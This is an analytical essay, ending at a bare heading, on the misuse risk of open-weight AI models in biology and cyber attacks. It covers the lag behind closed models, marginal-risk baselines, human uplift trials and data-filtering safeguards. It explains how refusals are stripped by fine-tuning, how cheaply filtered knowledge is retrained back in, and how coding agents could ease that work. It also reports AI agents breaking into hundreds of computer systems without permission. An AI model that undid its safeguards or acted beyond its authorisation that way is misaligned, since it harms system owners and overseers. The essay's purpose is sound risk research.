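Claude Opus 4's level in biology is hard to establish because the model refuses many biology questions. In April 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio compared it with an early version of GPT-5.5, a model almost a year newer, on two tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on one test and over 90% on the other, which concerns especially dangerous viruses. On the questions it did answer, it outscored GPT-5.5. This could be because Opus 4 is unusually good at biology, in which case an open model that matches it in general ability may still be well behind it in biology. It could also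 be because Opus 4 refused the harder questions and answered the easier ones.

The lag may be longer in biology. Some developers of open-weight models filter hazardous biology out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Some companies may also be catching up by training on the outputs of closed models, which could leave gaps where those models refuse to answer. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on cyber ones, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and the copied material would lack those answers. Closed models also tightly restrict answers about dangerous biology, so a model trained on their outputs might be weak there too. This explanation depends on Kratsios's accusation, which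 is unproven.

Other evidence suggests a shorter lag. Open-weight models are closest to the frontier on scientific knowledge and furthest behind on long practical tasks. On CAISI's run of a test of expert scientific reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%. That was slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6, a model about two months older, and five percentage points lower than GPT-5.5. If a novice mainly needs a knowledgeable adviser to explain what went wrong in the laboratory, the gap might be smaller in biology than in cyber attacks. AISI reported in December 2025 that frontier models already outperformed PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting.

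The uncertainty is partly about what to measure. A model can carry out much of a cyber attack by itself, and testers can watch it succeed or fail. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and manual skill, so in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* SecureBio expects the danger to increase gradually, with no clear threshold. Frontier models' scores on SecureBio's index, which combines several biology tests, have risen steadily, but a higher score does not show that a novice could do more in a real laboratory with the model's help.

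Open-weight models have weaker safeguards in biology than closed models. SecureBio wrote 542 questions for its BioTIER test, 398 of which a model should refuse to answer for the general public, and put them to 52 models. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious closed models refused nearly all of the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio argues that the safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if a capable and permissive alternative is free to download, and it estimates that such an alternative is about four months behind the frontier. That estimate matches Epoch's figure for general ability, so the argument depends on the assumption that the gap is the same in biology.

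It seems more likely than not that some open-weight model has now reached Claude Opus 4's level in biology, because at least seven months have passed since an open-weight model matched it in general ability. But this is an inference from related abilities, and the case for step 2 is weaker in biology than in computer security.

### What the delay gives defenders

The lag is part of the adaptation buffer, and AISI points out that defenders with access to the best closed models can use this time to act first. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the clearest example. According to SecureBio, the company gave selected firms and government agencies early access so they could find and fix weaknesses in important systems before others could exploit them. SecureBio adds that this worked because one company chose to do it, and that no permanent arrangement would make it happen again.

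In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November, and CAISI's estimate of eight months would put it in December. AISI warns against using its estimate to predict a date in this way, because open-weight models may not match such a large jump after the usual lag. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that open-weight models were still some way behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

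Defenders also lose some of their lead time because security fixes take time to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. But a company that uses its months of warning to find and fix a flaw can still expose its users in the days before the fix reaches them. Delivering fixes faster may be as useful as lengthening the lag between frontier and open-weight models.

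The same lag helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can write and distribute a fix within weeks, but new vaccines and new rules on the sale of genetic material usually take years. A lag of four to eight months gives governments time to notice a dangerous ability, and perhaps to warn laboratories and suppliers, but seldom enough time to build a new defence.

Developers of open-weight models can choose to lengthen the lag. Moonshot says it removed the cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro because it aims not to release weights that would push cyber ability beyond what already exists. If the removal worked, the gap in cyber attack ability could grow while the gap in general ability kept shrinking. That would depend on each company making the same choice with every release, and on the missing skills being hard to restore.

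## What a released model adds to an attacker's chances

A model can do well on difficult tests and still add little to an attacker's chances, because the attacker already had something nearly as good or because the model doesn't help with the hardest part of the attack. Step 3 of the argument holds that released models do improve an attacker's chances. The result of testing this claim depends heavily on what a new model is compared with.

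### Three baselines for marginal risk

Marginal risk is a difference between two chances:

marginal risk = chance of success with the new model − chance of success without it

An attacker without the released model could be in at least three situations. They might have only search engines and books, the best open-weight model already published, or a closed model, in which case much depends on whether its safeguards hold. Suppose a novice has a 6% chance of completing some harmful task with a newly released model whose refusals someone has removed. This figure and the others below are invented.

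| What the attacker would otherwise use | Chance without the new model | Chance with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
| Best existing open-weight model | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| Closed model, safeguards holding | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Closed model, safeguards bypassed | 8% | 6% | Nothing |

The developer could truthfully describe this release as adding five points, one point or nothing, depending on the baseline. Attackers will presumably use the best tool they can get, so the fairest baseline for a single release is the highest of these chances available to them. The release adds nothing if they can bypass the closed model's safeguards, and one point over the existing open-weight model if they can't. If 200 people made the attempt, that one point would mean two more successes on average.

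Better safeguards on closed models therefore raise the marginal risk of open ones. When a company makes its closed model harder to misuse, attackers lose the option in the bottom row, and an unchanged open model becomes more useful by comparison. This has probably happened in biology, where the best-defended closed models have become much harder to misuse.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

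OpenAI used two of these baselines before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated the possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that this is a poor guide, since a determined attacker can modify the model first. OpenAI therefore removed the refusals from gpt-oss itself and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

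They compared the result with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to estimate the most an attacker could get by bypassing its safeguards. This version is the baseline in the bottom row of the table.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that scientists rarely write down) and did worse than o3 on the others. SecureBio ran four other tests, on which the model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often not by much. It led most clearly on troubleshooting questions that PhD scientists had written from laboratory protocols they had used themselves.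 It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

The extra training made little difference to hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve three quarters of a professional-level hacking set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

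OpenAI's case for release addressed both absolute and marginal risk. On absolute risk, the modified gpt-oss was on the whole no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model meets that threshold if it can give novices enough help to create a known biological threat. On marginal risk, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to biological capability without significantly advancing what was possible, and OpenAI considered this in deciding to publish.

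The claim about absolute risk is more useful, because it would hold even if no other company had published anything. But it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of o3, and the margin below the biology threshold may not have been wide. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, released a month before gpt-oss, as having reached that threshold.

OpenAI gave the special training only to its own model, gpt-oss. The same training would presumably have improved the Chinese open-weight models too, so the true lead of gpt-oss was probably smaller than the results suggest, which would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. But OpenAI acknowledges that its training data were limited and its tools fairly simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

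### How small steps add up

The same researchers warned against relying on marginal risk alone. They wrote that a series of releases could gradually make open-weight models dangerous even if no single release was a clear jump.

The ratchet objection is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it adds no more than two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, compared with the best open-weight model so far. If the chance is 1% without AI and each release adds the full two points, the first release raises it to 3%, the second to 5% and the sixth to 13%. Attackers are then 13 times as likely to succeed as they were without AI, even though all six developers can prove to an auditor that they kept to the rule, and nobody decided that 13% was acceptable. At the pace of 2026, when major open-weight models came out every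 month or two, six releases might take less than a year.

Withholding the sixth model would prevent only two points of the twelve-point increase, because the first five are already on people's machines. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible measure for a company deciding whether to publish one model, but a bad way to decide how much risk to allow in total. For that, developers need a fixed baseline, such as an attacker without AI, or a ceiling on what any released model may be able to do, such as OpenAI's threshold.

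A ceiling set by one company does not bind the others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models and how several governments regulate them, finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. In the invented example, a company that stopped at 9% while its competitors went to 13% would lose users and prevent very little.

Another possible rule is Moonshot's stated aim for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is not to push cyber ability beyond what already exists. If "what already exists" means other open-weight models, no new release could exceed the cyber ability of earlier ones, and the increase from one release to the next would stop. If it includes closed models, open-weight models could keep improving until they match the best closed ones.

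### What novices gain on a computer

Test scores like OpenAI's measure the model, but an attacker's chances also depend on how well a person can use it. Two trials published in February 2026 measured this for biology by giving some novices access to AI and others only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) covered work done entirely on a computer. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding problems, mostly one each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those with AI could use several leading closed models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

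After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22%. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

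The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%, so the novices were probably overruling good answers or asking poor questions. Uplift could therefore grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Since these were closed models, the finding suggests that in mid-2025 an open-weight model with its refusals removed would have offered little extra freedom for this kind of work. But the test questions were about biology with legitimate uses, and the models might have been more likely to refuse a request that was plainly about a weapon.

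The study has some weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, and some had tested language models before, which could make them better at using AI than a typical novice. Even with AI, participants got most questions wrong.

### What novices gain in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instruction or protocols, and participants had to pick the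 right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus commonly used in research. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

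Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. From all the data combined, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

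That range includes both a moderate harm and a more than twofold benefit. With so few people finishing in either group, the trial was too small to narrow it further. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, so they overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help.

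The tasks were easier than a real attacker's because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to join the stages into a single project. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, get help from other people and use a newer model.

### Why the two trials disagree

Hong and colleagues suggest that biology tests overstate what novices can do with AI. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert reading a model's answer can often tell when it is wrong, while a novice may not know what to ask or which part of an answer to distrust. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the correct ones.

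Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells is more useful than reading about it. Many participants did not make full use of the tools they had, and two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. However, there is little sign that heavier users did better.

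Time may also explain part of the gap. Suppose a novice has to work out a procedure and then carry it out. With the internet and several weeks, they have an 80% chance of working it out, and AI raises that to 95%. If they then have an 8% chance of carrying it out, with or without AI, their overall chance rises only from 6.4% to 7.6%. A test that covers only the first step and allows a few hours could show a much larger gain.

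One result in the computer study fits this explanation. AI helped on every set of tasks except a virology design problem, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. AI may have added little because the novices already had the right document, although model refusals and a mistake in the participants' instructions make the result hard to interpret.

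Both trials used closed models from mid-2025, but their results are more relevant to open-weight models now than they were then. By April 2026 at the latest, anyone could download a model that matched Claude Opus 4 overall, and both trials had used Claude Opus 4. The laboratory group also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so its access was fairly close to having an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards. If open-weight models have also caught up in biology, it is reasonable to estimate that a model downloaded today would give a novice a modest and uncertain benefit in the laboratory.

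People with some training might gain more than novices, since they can recognise a bad answer and already know how to handle equipment. Developers are partly concerned about such users. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, a possibility that a trial with novices does not test.

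### Whether terrorists would use it

Even a large uplift matters only if somebody wants to use it. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, argues that many of the feared attacks remain hypothetical. Terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with a small mechanical device that reminded motorists when their parking ran out. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed a serious ability to use them. According to the article, such attacks are rare largely because making and deploying the weapons still takes a great deal of skill and knowledge.

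The article also argues that preparing for imaginary catastrophes takes money and attention from more likely threats. A forecast by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is similar in tone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely on commercial models and open-source tools, with a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect.

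The usual reply is that the rarity of past attacks is not very reassuring, because few people have ever had both the ability and the wish to carry one out, and AI could change that. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse AI risks, describes a version of this argument by the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap, and AI could give the second group the skills of the first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and argues that similar groups could do far more damage with AI. Aum's members included trained scientists. Most groups lack them, and the worry is that a model could partly make up for this.

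Terrorists are interested in AI. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told her they had begun using AI years ago. She also cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Ingram writes in *The Handler Was the App* that Juelich's research on Boko Haram and its rival faction draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members. In one case Ingram recounts, a commander whose fighters kept dying in the trenches around army bases asked a chatbot how they could jump the trenches on motorcycles. The fighters practised until they could do it, and then took a base.

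This is good evidence that terrorists will not ignore AI, but it also fits the sceptics' view of what terrorists will use AI for, since motorcycles are cheap, reliable and familiar. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) therefore urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. But conventional attacks fall outside the seven-step argument, and using AI to improve its motorcycles does not bring a group closer to a biological weapon.

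The two sides disagree mainly about which barrier matters. If would-be attackers mostly lack knowledge, AI could help them a great deal. If they mostly lack materials and practical skill, it will help less, and measures such as screening DNA orders will still obstruct them. The laboratory trial gives the sceptics some support, since novices with free access to leading models and a working laboratory failed at the core tasks about 95% of the time. But the sceptics' historical evidence is about typical groups, and a single unusual group could cause a biological catastrophe.

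### How the evidence differs between types of attack

The evidence for step 3 is strongest for cyber attacks, because there the model can do much of the work itself. What models add has also grown quickly. In August 2025, the modified gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. Eleven months later, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network. The simulations differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss clearly can't be assumed to hold for later models.

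The ratchet also appears in the same simulation, where Kimi K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier. Someone who compared the two might have called the difference moderate, but the gap between Kimi K3 and the open-weight models of a year before would probably have looked much larger.

Closed models have also broken into real networks. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that during 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into hundreds of American and Australian computer systems without permission, some run by governments. No human attacker needed to direct the agents, so a released model of similar ability could be dangerous even in the hands of people who know little about hacking.

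Real damage is harder to predict. Criminals could already break into weakly defended networks without AI, so a model helps partly by making attempts cheaper and more frequent. According to the CTC Sentinel article, cyber attacks by hostile states and criminal gangs are potentially a far greater risk than AI-enabled terrorism, though criminals' use of AI has not yet greatly disrupted the business of cybercrime. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses a news report that AI companies expect a catastrophe within six to twelve months, most likely a cyber attack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Lawson is unconvinced and points out that people have made similar predictions about cyber attacks for thirty years.

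In biology, controlled trials with people provide better evidence than exists for most AI risks, but they show only a modest and uncertain benefit in the laboratory. The potential harm is also much greater, so even a small increase in the chance of success could matter.

The evidence for chemical weapons is more indirect. The Tech Against Terrorism pilot found that models discussed improvised chemical weapons fairly readily, but their answers may have been wrong. *Dark Speculation* cites a 2022 report in which a specialised molecule-design model, not a general chatbot, designed a range of toxic compounds, including a known nerve agent. Someone with a design would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the substance without being poisoned or caught. Neither of the two human trials tested chemistry, so they don't measure how much a novice would gain.

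Records of actual misuse give little basis for comparing open-weight models with closed ones. The Government Accountability Office's attack plans came from closed models. OpenAI has reported attackers using language models to write phishing messages and malicious code, but a company can report only what it sees on its own service. Misuse of open-weight models is therefore likely to be under-recorded, and a shortage of public cases would be weak evidence that it is rare.

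A Belfer Center pre-mortem from October 2026, which Juelich co-wrote with Stephen Casper and others, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. Casper told Pazzanese that the group counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. He expects the attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

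That prediction is plausible, since attackers have good reason to avoid well-defended models, but it is broad. It would be wrong only if the attacker used a closed model with good safeguards, so it would come true even if the attacker used a carelessly guarded commercial chatbot and open weights played no part. And an attacker who did use a downloaded model might still have managed with an older model or with none.

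## Safeguards built to survive release

Step 4 of the argument is that no other safeguard built into the weights makes up for the loss of refusals. The best counterexample would be a model whose developer had kept the dangerous material out of its training text. If someone removed that model's refusals, it would no longer decline dangerous questions, but it would lack the knowledge to answer them.

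### Declining to answer and not knowing

An ordinary user may not be able to tell a model that refuses a question from one that never learned the answer, but the difference shows when someone trains the model further. A small adjustment to the weights can remove a refusal, because only the model's behaviour has to change. If the model never learned the answer, an attacker needs text containing the missing facts and enough training for the model to learn them.

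Researchers usually measure this effort in training steps, with the model processing one batch of text per step. They also count tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the best-known test of the idea in *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared in August 2025 and then at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They suspected that earlier safeguards had failed because developers applied them after pretraining, when the knowledge was already in the model.

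### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The researchers, several of them from the UK AISI, wanted language models that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal. They filtered the training text in two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and a simple program searched every training document for them. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. A classifier, a small model trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then assessed the full text of the rest. The classifier processed so few documents that it used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

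The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word search flagged. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final part that used more specialised text. Using the classifier in the final part reduced the share deleted to about 5%, so nearly half of the documents the word search flagged there were probably harmless.

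The researchers then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. These models are small compared with Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters.

The researchers measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can easily beat chance on such tests without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this one, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

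The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge outside biology, and the researchers saw no loss of other unrelated abilities.

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could. Training on harmless, unrelated text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added to an unfiltered model. This is good evidence that the unfiltered model had kept the knowledge, since harmless text could not have taught it.

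Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gave it. The researchers wrote 1,000 further questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no defence in the study worked when the attacker both supplied the passage and retrained the model.

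O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is a fair reply for simple facts but a weaker one for long projects, where the hard part may be knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues note that experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and suggest that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test on large ones. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still give worse advice than an unfiltered one.

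The team also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't work and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the invented documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Unlearning and training for tamper resistance

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, which is the most expensive part of building a model. Developers would prefer a method they could apply to a finished model.

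Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. The developer trains the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while keeping its performance on everything else. Some methods scramble the internal signals that hazardous text produces in the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that unlearning obscured hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and that training on as few as ten more examples broke leading methods.

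In tamper-resistance training, the developer simulates attempts to bring the knowledge back and adjusts the weights so that those attempts make less progress. The weakness is that a real attacker may try something the developer did not simulate.

According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo unlearning and safety training within dozens of training steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers attack the same models, the best withstand only several hundred steps. The most resistant models also tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

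More recent work has gone back to pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak in medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only weakened the model to the level of one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing. The effect of filtering words and phrases grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that matter for misuse are far larger.

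In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a second measure. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. A model of about a billion parameters trained this way needed 20 times as much further training as one trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. For their smallest models, the factor was three.

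| Safeguard | Further training before it gave way | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Dozens of steps | Casper and colleagues |
| Training for tamper resistance | Several hundred steps in independent tests | Casper and colleagues |
| Filtering, biology questions | Resisted up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Filtering, medical text | 0.1 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
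| Filtering and suppression, medical text | 2.1 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |

The two results for filtering alone differ by a factor of about 3,000. The models and filters were different, but much of the gap probably comes from how each study defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict the wording of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could, while O'Brien and colleagues tested models with factual questions. A model presumably needs much less text to pick up a field's vocabulary and style than to learn its contents. So neither number is a reliable measure of how long a real safeguard would last.

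*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a theoretical example of a model that contains no information about the excluded data but still recovers after a single training step. Real models may not behave like that, but the example means that a developer can't prove a model safe merely by showing that the knowledge is absent. The developer also has to show that the model would be slow to learn it.

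### What 10,000 steps cost an attacker

Ten thousand steps is far more than several hundred, but it is still cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* attacks would cost about $50 in rented computing. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the number the model processed in its original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

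They are more hopeful that attackers would struggle to find the right text. The documents and test questions in their experiment were fairly harmless, yet they came from a research project that had cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material might be harder to collect, because the attacker would need to know which sources were correct. But nobody knows how good the collection would have to be, and an attacker may want only one narrow piece of knowledge.

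Larger models might raise the price, because each step costs more. They may also learn from fewer examples, which would lower it again.

### BioRiskEval and models of biological sequences

Some open-weight models process DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to study mutations and design new proteins, but developers worry that others could use them to make a pathogen more dangerous. Several developers have therefore left the sequences of certain viruses out of their training data.

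*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether filtering a model's training data works as a safeguard. The paper applies it mainly to Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. In some cases a little further training restored the missing knowledge, while in others even long training achieved little. Some of the knowledge had apparently never been absent, since even before any retraining the model's internal signals contained enough information to predict certain properties of viruses about as well as a model trained without a filter.

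*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes Evo 2's predictions as too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. On one task, the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect. The paper still describes filtering as a useful first step, but not a complete defence.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AISI and SecureBio, trained their own protein models with and without filtering, so they could measure its effect more directly. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, but left the rest of their performance largely intact. However, further training restored nearly all of the lost ability, and it cost no more than about $80 for the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

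These results apply only partly to chatbots. Sequences from different organisms follow many of the same rules, so a model trained on some of them can probably infer part of what it has never seen. A fact about laboratory practice is harder to infer from unrelated prose.

Filtering can also have less effect than expected in an ordinary language model. After filtering the training text of gpt-oss, OpenAI expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same filter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports no such gap. OpenAI's researchers took some consolation in this, since an attacker might not gain much by restoring the removed biology. The more obvious reading is that the filter missed most of the relevant material. Casper and colleagues think the details of a filter may determine whether it works,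 and complain that developers seldom publish them.

### Why cyber skill is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works when the unwanted knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A fact about a particular pathogen fits that description. It may appear in a few thousand papers, and a model trained without them can still write contracts, translate or explain how cells divide, so most customers would notice little difference.

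Hacking skill does not come from such a small set of sources. To attack a program, a model has to understand code, notice mistakes in it, write more code and try again when something fails. It learns all of this from ordinary programming. A developer could delete every document about hacking and still produce a model that found flaws, because programmers have to find flaws to repair their own work. Developers are also trying hard to fix the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back at hacking, because every customer would benefit.

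Defenders need the same knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests a way of labelling dangerous material during training instead of deleting it. When it moved from biology to cybersecurity, the paper had to add extra examples of legitimate security work, because harmless security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise have refused too much. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skill as an unsolved problem.

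Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent attempt to build safeguards that survive release. Removing cyber-related material could plausibly remove specialised knowledge, such as how particular past attacks worked. It is less likely to remove the ability to devise new ones, and a model that can search the web could look up much of the missing knowledge.

Filtering has limits in biology too, because skill at laboratory troubleshooting draws on the same training text as legitimate research. A filter can remove facts about dangerous organisms more easily than the general ability to work out why an experiment failed. Chemistry probably resembles biology, since much of the relevant knowledge is also factual, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

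### Whether coding agents lower the barrier

Putting knowledge back into a filtered model takes computing power, suitable text, and the skill to retrain it. Computing power is already cheap at the scale of these experiments. Skill has been a more serious obstacle, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may still lack it.

Coding agents, which are models that write and run programs with little supervision, are likely to remove much of that obstacle. Retraining a model is a software task with a measurable result, and agents are good at those. Researchers in this field already use AI for part of the work, and *Removing Information Content* discloses that AI tools helped design and run its experiments. An attacker can also use an agent without a company's permission, because some open-weight models are built for this kind of work. The American start-up Reflection built its open-weight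 model Beam specifically for coding and agentic work, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Agents help less with the text. They can collect documents quickly, but somebody has to judge which ones are correct and relevant, and neither a novice nor the filtered model can do that. An agent that knew enough biology to choose well could advise the attacker directly, so the attacker would have little reason to repair the filtered model. For a novice, filtering's protection may therefore depend more on the scarcity of good text than on the number of steps.

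The cost of overcoming any such safeguard will also fall. At most, a safeguard can force an attacker to spend what it would cost to train a comparable model from scratch, and that cost has been dropping for years. If overcoming a safeguard cost $10,000 today and the cost halved every year, it would be $1,250 in three years. Filtering a model therefore delays misuse and leaves time to put other defences in place.

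### Who reports filtering

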